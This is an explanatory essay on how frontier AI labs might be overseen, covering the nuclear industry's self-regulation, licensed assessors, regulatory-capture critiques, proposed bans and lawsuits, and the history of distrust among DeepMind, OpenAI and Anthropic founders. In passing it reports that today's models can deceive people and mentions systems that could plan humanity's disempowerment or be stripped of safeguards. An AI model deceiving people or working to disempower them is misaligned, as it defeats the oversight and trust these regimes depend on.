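American nuclear operators built a much stronger body after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company running a nuclear power plant joined. Unlike FINRA's rules, the institute's standards do not need a government agency's approval, but members have strong reasons to follow them.

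Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and rate it. The institute shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of their peers. The reports are confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly but leaves the public unable to judge the inspections. The ratings also affect what a company pays for insurance. The industry's insurer, which the operators own together, requires them to belong to the institute.

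The institute has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant. For years the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of the institute, Joseph Rees argued that the institute's authority rested partly on the threat of the Commission. The title refers to the nuclear companies' belief that an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

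Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the years after the institute's founding. The Commission was also tightening its rules, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to the institute. The two bodies together still didn't catch everything. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, inspectors missed acid damage that had eaten through most of the reactor vessel's thick steel lid by the time workers found it in 2002.

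Frontier labs would find this arrangement harder to copy. Most nuclear operators in 1979 had a local monopoly, so a company lost nothing by helping another run its plant better. Labs compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival lab could learn valuable secrets. Independent evaluators would reduce that danger, but they wouldn't put the same peer pressure on a chief executive.

Insurance would be easier to copy. Trout proposed requiring the major developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a single mutual insurer that they own together. Each lab would then have a financial reason to care how its rivals behave, and the insurer could inspect them all. The law would not let a lab meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. But Thomas noted that even in nuclear power, private insurers together cover only $500 million per policy, less than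 the cover for a single airliner. A mutual insurer could therefore put pressure on careless labs but could not pay for a true catastrophe.

### Enough assessors, and the right ones

A shortage of assessors could turn a safety check into a barrier. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, warned that if only a few firms can do the assessments and each takes months, the wait will have the same effect as a ban. It suggested publishing waiting times and letting developers take evidence from one assessor to another.

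This objection is stronger against Hassabis's plan than against the FRONTIER Act. If a model must pass a test before release, a queue for testing delays the release. Under the Act, assessment continues all year, a lab doesn't need a pass before releasing a model, and it doesn't have to hire an assessor until a year after one with spare capacity is licensed. The newsletter also raised concerns about a lab of 12 engineers, but it acknowledged that only very large developers would need a licensed assessor. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, considers the use of private specialists one of the bill's strengths because they have more capacity than the Commerce Department.

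Officials must also trust the assessors. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that these ties had nearly ruled them out for the Trump administration. David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Under licensing, officials would judge evaluators by published criteria instead of such suspicions, but an administration could also refuse licences to evaluators it disliked.

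Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, said in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. The government would then avoid the problem of choosing private assessors, but it would need to hire the same scarce experts on lower salaries.

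### Who pays the assessor, and who runs the body

An assessor that depends on a lab's fees has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act lets each very large developer choose its own verification organisation, but the organisation must prove that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. It can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected. It keeps the licence if it reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the lab ignored, so it has a good reason to report faults. The Under Secretary can also order a second assessment to check the first.

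But the bill protects a licensed assessor from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless assessor would risk only its licence. Without this protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, since a single claim could bankrupt an assessor. An agency could reduce the incentive to please clients in another way, by assigning assessors to labs instead of letting the labs choose.

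A single industry body would prevent labs from shopping for lenient assessors, but its largest members might control it. Critics fear that they would write rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Thomas replied that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. That is a good answer about new competitors, but it doesn't address the risk that all the members will agree on rules that are too easy, much as the Nasdaq dealers in effect agreed on their prices. The public's only protections against that are the independent directors and an agency willing to overrule the body.

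Thomas expected an AI body to have about a dozen members, few enough for officials and the public to watch closely. But a small membership makes the threat of expulsion less credible to the labs. FINRA can bar one of 3,000 brokerages without disturbing the market, whereas closing OpenAI would cut off a huge number of users and businesses. A regulator is more likely to use a narrower penalty, such as suspending a single model, which both Thomas's plan and the FRONTIER Act allow.

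## The case against trusting the labs' requests

Two camps that otherwise agree on little distrust the labs' requests for regulation. Republicans and start-up investors mostly fear rules that would protect the largest labs from competition, while progressives and consumer groups mostly fear that rules the labs helped write would be too weak. Both camps also ask why a lab that believes its own warnings doesn't slow down now.

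### How a costly rule can pay

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because they profit from it. A government can, for example, keep new competitors out of a market, which a company can't do for itself. The few companies that benefit each gain a lot, so they lobby hard, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight back. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never let in a new major carrier.

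A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors so much that prices rise by more than its costs do. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in a 1983 paper. For example, if audits, lawyers and paperwork cost every AI developer a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's.

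| Developer | Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $20 billion | 0.05% |
| Mid-sized rival | $500 million | 2% |
| Start-up | $50 million | 20% |

The start-up has to raise its prices sharply or close. If the large lab can then charge 1% more without losing customers, it earns an extra $200 million a year after spending $10 million. A 0.05% increase would be enough to cover the $10 million.

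Such rules also attract sincere supporters. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in government, described the resulting alliance in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it was wrong, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they had no legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. In AI, researchers who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and the big labs are the bootleggers, though the head of a lab could easily both fear a catastrophe and profit from the rules.

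But the fact that a company would profit from regulation doesn't tell us whether the danger is real. When Upton Sinclair exposed the filth of Chicago's meatpacking plants in 1906, the large packers had already supported federal inspection for 15 years, because it helped them sell meat in Europe. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), citing the economist Patrick Newman, recounts that they got the Treasury to pay for the inspectors and the rules extended to their smaller competitors. The packers gained from the rules, but the meat really was filthy. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, argues that an AI danger can likewise be both real and commercially useful to the company warning about it. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the warnings because of who gives them, but it doesn't answer a critic who objects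 to a particular rule.

### Sacks, Vance and the start-ups

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, objects to particular rules. In October 2025, when he was the White House's "AI czar", he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling loss of control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", though he sees no evidence to justify the alarm. In August 2026 he called the proposed industry body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences.

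When Amodei published his five principles on 30 November, Sacks replied that they imposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models. According to VandeHei and Allen, he also wrote that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. He also attacked a draft bill that had been circulating in Congress since October and that he said Anthropic had written. Its threshold for a frontier model was 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In a post quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks wrote that a start-up that further trained an open-weight model of that size for its own purposes would "presumably" take on all the duties.

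Vice President JD Vance was also suspicious. In September he told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging for regulation, and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He named no company and didn't explain what the companies hoped to gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*. He still said he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would keep the United States ahead of China.

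*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) sets out the views of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. It warns that without start-ups, "large, deep-pocketed incumbents will control the market". It calls for the law to punish people who use AI to commit fraud or to discriminate, and supports a national transparency standard for models. Like others in Sacks's profession, the firm profits if start-ups do well, so one can ask who benefits from its proposals too.

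Open-weight developers have a further problem, because they can't supervise what other people do with a model after downloading it. Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) argued that open development depends on there being no central gatekeeper, so a law that required one would end it. That would rid the big labs of the one kind of competitor they can't fully control.

Anthropic answers that small companies would be exempt. Its June framework covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or very high research spending, so the start-up in the table would pay nothing. The FRONTIER Act also reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies. These limits largely meet the start-ups' objection if the final law includes a revenue or spending test, but Sacks has a point if the law uses only computing power to decide who is covered.

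The exemption does less for a mid-sized rival. A company just over the $500 million line would pay 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the large lab, and it is more likely than a tiny start-up to threaten the leaders. Even exempt start-ups would lose an open-weight model they had hoped to build on if a regulator stopped a large company from releasing its weights.

OhmyNews suggested a threshold of 10²⁷ operations instead. That would exempt more start-ups, but also any dangerous model trained with less computing power. Anthropic expects the computing power needed to build such models to fall, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and has proposed reviewing its criteria at least once a year. Any exemption for small companies also reduces safety. VandeHei and Allen pointed out that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially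 ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

Liability offers another way to test the labs' motives. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* argues that audits are a fixed cost, whereas liability grows with what a product does. If legal claims cost every company 1% of its revenue, the large lab in the table would pay $200 million and the start-up $500,000. A lab that wanted protection from competitors would therefore ask for audits and keep quiet about liability. Townhall noted that Amodei's September essay had not mentioned product liability. In a November passage quoted by thezvi, however, Amodei wrote that AI laws should leave existing liability intact. This is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic only wants protection, though an essay costs much less than a lobbying campaign for the same thing.

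### Companies that draft their own limits

Dave Karpf, an American scholar of politics and technology, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because the company already does the testing it wants the law to require of its competitors.

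Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators could stay independent. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that, he argued, will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people with a large stake in the company. Karpf compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. Supervisors inside banks are different, he wrote, because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

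Conservatives have made the same complaint. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic had since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That contract gives Accenture a good financial reason to please the company it evaluates.

Karpf overstated his case when he wrote that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei had already called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to control the pace of AI development, because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. By November he wanted the law to require evaluators. But a lab could obey such a law and still choose and pay its own evaluators, so Karpf's argument about salaries still holds.

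Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, also asked who would select the evaluators. She welcomed Amodei's call to slow down, but suspected it could be an attempt to head off government regulation as public pressure grew. She wrote that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts, and that Hassabis's standards body would give them too much influence over its funding and organisation. She wanted a public institution with its own experts instead. If the government called for the slowdown, people would have less reason to suspect the labs' motives.

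Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said Amodei's September plan "doesn't go nearly far enough". In a video reported in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), he compared AI executives to priests who speak Latin to keep everyone else from understanding. He challenged Amodei to publish his own estimate of the chance of doom, and called for a ban on self-improving AI and for civil and criminal liability when an AI system breaks the law. Amodei would hold a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Khanna did not mention such a condition, so under his version even a careful company might be liable for what its model did.

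Some safety researchers fear that weak rules would be worse than none. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that AI companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This would also be regulatory capture, but through rules that are too easy for the big labs rather than, as Sacks describes, too hard for the small ones. Exempting start-ups would not address this problem, but a tougher standard and assessors whom the labs don't pay would help.

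### A ban and a lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the government, rather than the labs, to decide what advanced AI can be developed and released. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The state could dissolve a company that broke the ban, a punishment called the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison.

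*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also qualifies if it matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Models already on sale might meet the second definition. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is stricter and requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Whether the ban covers existing products would depend on which version applies. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call lists among these the capacity to deceive people, which today's models have.

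Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in their own names, endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill.

On 12 November, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked for an immediate order to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar ban in September because it wanted "a more measured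 approach".

The plaintiffs rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition. They argue that the companies violate the state's policy of developing AI safely, create a public nuisance and endanger other people's computer systems. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. The nonprofits say the companies harmed them by forcing them to divert money and staff from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. The nonprofits will probably find it much harder to prove that a future catastrophe justifies a freeze today.

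The plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the labs. They quote Elon Musk on the destruction of civilisation, and a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This counts against the theory that the warnings are only marketing, since a company that exaggerates the danger of its product gives its opponents material for a lawsuit. But the requested order would suit some defendants better than others. It would freeze the five companies in their current positions, keeping the leader ahead, and leave everyone else free to catch up.

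### "Go ahead"

On 13 September, the day after Amodei first called for pacing, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead". In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission. He thought slowing down would even be good business, because customers wanted reliable products and a damaging cyberattack by the companies' models would expose them to enormous claims. Vance said on a podcast, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop."

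Sanders's office similarly complained that the big AI companies had said they would pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that the labs decided when to release their own models, yet none had named a model it would delay as part of Amodei's plan.

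The labs reply that a company which slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Sacks's claim of a duopoly was meant to counter this argument, because if only two companies matter, only two have to hold back. But by the end of November Google had released Gemini 4, which OhmyNews said some reviewers rated above Claude and ChatGPT at coding and other tasks. That undercuts Sacks's claim, but OhmyNews concluded from it that Amodei wanted everyone to slow down because a rival was catching up. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it", but such an agreement between competitors may raise antitrust problems.

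The labs' reply is weaker against the Sanders and Casar bill. A national ban would bind every American lab, so none could lose its lead to another. Only foreign developers could still catch up, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause. OpenAI used a related argument after Florida asked a judge in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that OpenAI's spokesman wanted rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". That is a fair objection to Florida's request, but it doesn't apply to an industry-wide ban.

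Both labs have also slowed down a little voluntarily since September, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if the improvements fall short. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, though smaller-scale research continues. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi found no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion.

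The charge that no lab has done anything is out of date. But the delays also show that Sacks was partly right, because a lab can exercise some caution without a law or its rivals' consent. The labs' argument for legislation is strongest for delays much longer than six weeks, which could make a company fall behind the frontier.

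## Whether developers can trust one another: from DeepMind and OpenAI to 2026

A lab that refuses to slow down alone assumes that its rivals would take advantage. The history behind that assumption is unusually well documented, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public years of private emails between the company's founders. They distrusted Google's leaders, and within two years they distrusted one another. Their distrust was of three kinds:

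- **Motives.** A developer fears what a rival would do with the power that advanced AI could give it.
- **Promises.** A developer doubts that a rival will keep its word once that becomes expensive.
- **Competence.** A developer accepts that a rival means well but doubts that it can make powerful AI safe.

The difference matters for regulation because an inspector can find out whether a lab tests its models, but not what its chief executive would do with control over them.

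### Musk, Page and the sale of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can. Musk met Hassabis in 2012. Metz, Weise and colleagues recount in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, Musk described his plan to settle Mars in case of a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there, which Musk hadn't considered. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote in *The control key* (2023) that Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it.

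He lost that window in 2014, when Google bought the company for $650 million. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused their two conditions, which Google accepted: a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology, and oversight of any AGI by an independent board of technologists and ethicists. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself, according to a blogger's *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

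Musk distrusted the motives of Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, according to Metz and colleagues, Page described a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk went further in court in 2026, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He testified that Page thought human extinction would be fine if AI survived, and that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. Two party guests spoke to Metz and colleagues, so the quarrel has some support beyond Musk's word, but the remark about extinction comes from Musk.

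The emails also complicate Musk's story about the insult. Sam Altman proposed a rival to Google on 25 May 2015, and Musk agreed to an outline of it on 24 June, before the July party where the quarrel may have happened. *The control key* puts the quarrel at a party in 2013 instead. If that date is right, the insult could have led to OpenAI.

### "Someone other than Google"

In his May email, Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", a line that Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* highlights. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. He said the new lab would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation".

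A month later Altman told Musk that he planned to hold back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, and then present it as the thoughts of someone building AI on what constraints the world needed. So OpenAI's founders supported regulation before the company existed, but chose to enter the race first. Altman's reasoning also left little room for restraint, because if nobody can stop AI, a developer who distrusts the leader can only try to overtake it.

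DeepMind's ethics board first met on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX. Musk, who had agreed to Altman's outline seven weeks earlier, chaired the meeting. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who later backed OpenAI, also attended. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard "to double-cross" Hassabis. The emails show that Musk had a serious conflict of interest when he took the chair, though not what he did with the information. Hassabis had good reason to feel betrayed.

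The board never met again. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby told Mounk that DeepMind and Google spent three years secretly negotiating a replacement. The talks failed because Google wouldn't give outsiders a say over its technology. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis and Suleyman got Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Google had promised independent oversight as a condition of the sale, but DeepMind's founders had no effective way to enforce that promise.

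OpenAI and DeepMind competed for staff from the day OpenAI launched. That morning, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and he suggested raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked Musk how much to offer recruits, and Musk told him to go higher. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

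Musk feared what would happen if DeepMind won, and his message contains no complaint that it was careless. Brockman testified in 2026 that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", Digitpatrox reported. Some of Musk's evidence was thin. He called Hassabis an evil genius partly because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*, according to the *Book review*.

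Proof that DeepMind was being careful would not have calmed this fear. Such proof is enough in an assurance game, but someone who expects a rival to use its victory to rule the world has a reason to race even if that rival is careful.

OpenAI's founders also had private reservations about their public promises. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his co-founders that they should become less open as they got closer to AGI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science" later. Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI didn't publish the exchange until 2024, so for eight years a rival or recruit who took the company's name literally couldn't have known about it.

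### The fear of a dictatorship turns on Musk

By 2017 the founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they agreed with Musk to set up a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares and the job of chief executive. In a September email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly, because the board would grow to perhaps 16 people and his influence would fall to about 25%.

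Sutskever and Brockman answered on 20 September. They reminded Musk that he was worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they were worried about it too. They wrote that it was therefore a bad idea "to create a structure where you could become a dictator if you ...". Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. The same email told Altman that they hadn't been able to "fully trust" his judgement either, because his stated reasons for wanting the title kept changing. Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

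The co-founders might have accepted Musk's control for a while. In August Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk who advised OpenAI, had sent him notes from a conversation with Sutskever and Brockman. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power over the company spread more widely after two or three years. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also said that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children.

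Altman was a defendant when he said this, so he had an interest in making Musk look bad. The 2017 emails are better evidence because nobody wrote them for a jury. They confirm that Musk asked for control and that his co-founders feared he would keep it. The co-founders couldn't find out what Musk would want once AGI existed, so they asked for an agreement that would make his intentions matter less.

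Musk left the board in February 2018. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) reported that he described a different betrayal in court, saying he had become sceptical of his co-founders' motives in 2017 because they wanted to "get rich" from a project meant for the public good. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion. Musk had also broken a promise. In November 2015 he had told the others to announce $1 billion in funding and said he would cover whatever other donors didn't, but he gave only about $38 million.

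### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he proposed custom AI chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

OpenAI turned the first of these ideas into a public promise in its charter, published that April. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

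If others had believed this promise, it could have prevented the most dangerous part of a race, because a leader that knew its closest rival would drop out and help could take its time over testing. But the clause works only with all three kinds of trust. OpenAI has to trust the other project's motives ("value-aligned") and competence ("safety-conscious"), and the other project has to believe that OpenAI will keep its promise.

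OpenAI alone judges whether a rival qualifies, and the charter gave no outsider the job of deciding when the trigger had been reached. OpenAI's founders set up the lab because they didn't trust DeepMind, so it is hard to see how DeepMind could have qualified. Keeping the promise would also cost a company that investors valued at $852 billion in May 2026 far more than it would have cost the small nonprofit that made it in 2018.

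### Each new lab was going to be the safer one

Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Metz and colleagues, citing five people familiar with the matter, report that he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. By this account, Amodei thought OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial. In 2021 about 15 of the researchers founded Anthropic. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left because of Microsoft or because it opposed selling AI, and said the disagreement was about how to do it. He has also said there is little point in arguing with someone else's vision when you can pursue your own.

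Mallaby called this pattern "a competitive safety thing" in his conversation with Mounk. Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on AI safety. Musk and Altman wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders wanted to be safer than OpenAI. Each group was very confident in itself. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed that their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. In January 2018, Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. By early 2021, some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers had left.

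At most one of these groups could have been right that it was the best. A developer that distrusts its rivals' competence and overrates its own has a well-intentioned reason to race, so its sincerity is poor evidence that it will hold back.

Distrust also made false information dangerous. In 2022 Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot. According to the *Book review*'s summary of Mallaby's account, OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release it and hurried out ChatGPT that November. The leading labs had been fairly cautious about releases until then, but Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." If the account is right, a reliable message from Anthropic might have delayed ChatGPT, though probably not for long.

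A year later, OpenAI's own directors decided they couldn't trust its chief executive, Altman, and dismissed him on 17 November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors put pressure on the board, and he was back within five days. Former directors testified in 2026 that they had acted because of a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, Bloomberg reported. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, said he didn't always tell the truth. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, she also claimed he had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need review by the company's deployment safety board.

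Altman told the jury he believed he was trustworthy. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found a breakdown in trust but concluded that the board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Whoever was right, the directors couldn't settle whether to believe Altman or make his dismissal last, even with access and legal authority that no rival has. A competitor that knows him only from his public statements is in a much weaker position.

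In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training its most powerful systems for six months. OpenAI dates the start of his new AI company, xAI, to the same month. To the other labs, the letter looked like a request to wait while he caught up, although wanting everyone to pause is consistent with preparing to compete in case they don't.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. He asked the court to award $150 billion to charity and to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

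Both sides appealed to the fear that led to OpenAI's founding. Musk argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that the founders hadn't wanted AGI "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents are". He said only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to build AGI.

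On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

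The verdict therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept its word or that Musk lied about his motives for suing. The case is useful mainly for the documents and testimony it produced. They suggest that the people who founded the leading American labs knew each other well and agreed about the danger, but still couldn't rely on one another's promises.

### Did OpenAI's founding end a safer plan?

Some people think the race could have been avoided. Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team, which would build AGI first and have time to make it safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said in 2025 that DeepMind had planned to get ahead with Google's resources and then use its lead to work on safety. In his view, OpenAI's founding "torpedoed" the plan, Windows Central reported.

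Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, so he didn't witness any of this. Mallaby is a better source, because he interviewed Hassabis at length and saw leaked internal documents. According to a passage from his book in the *Book review*, Hassabis thought a "singleton", a single project with no serious competitor, offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre. Mallaby writes that people who shared this vision saw OpenAI's founding as "the Fall".

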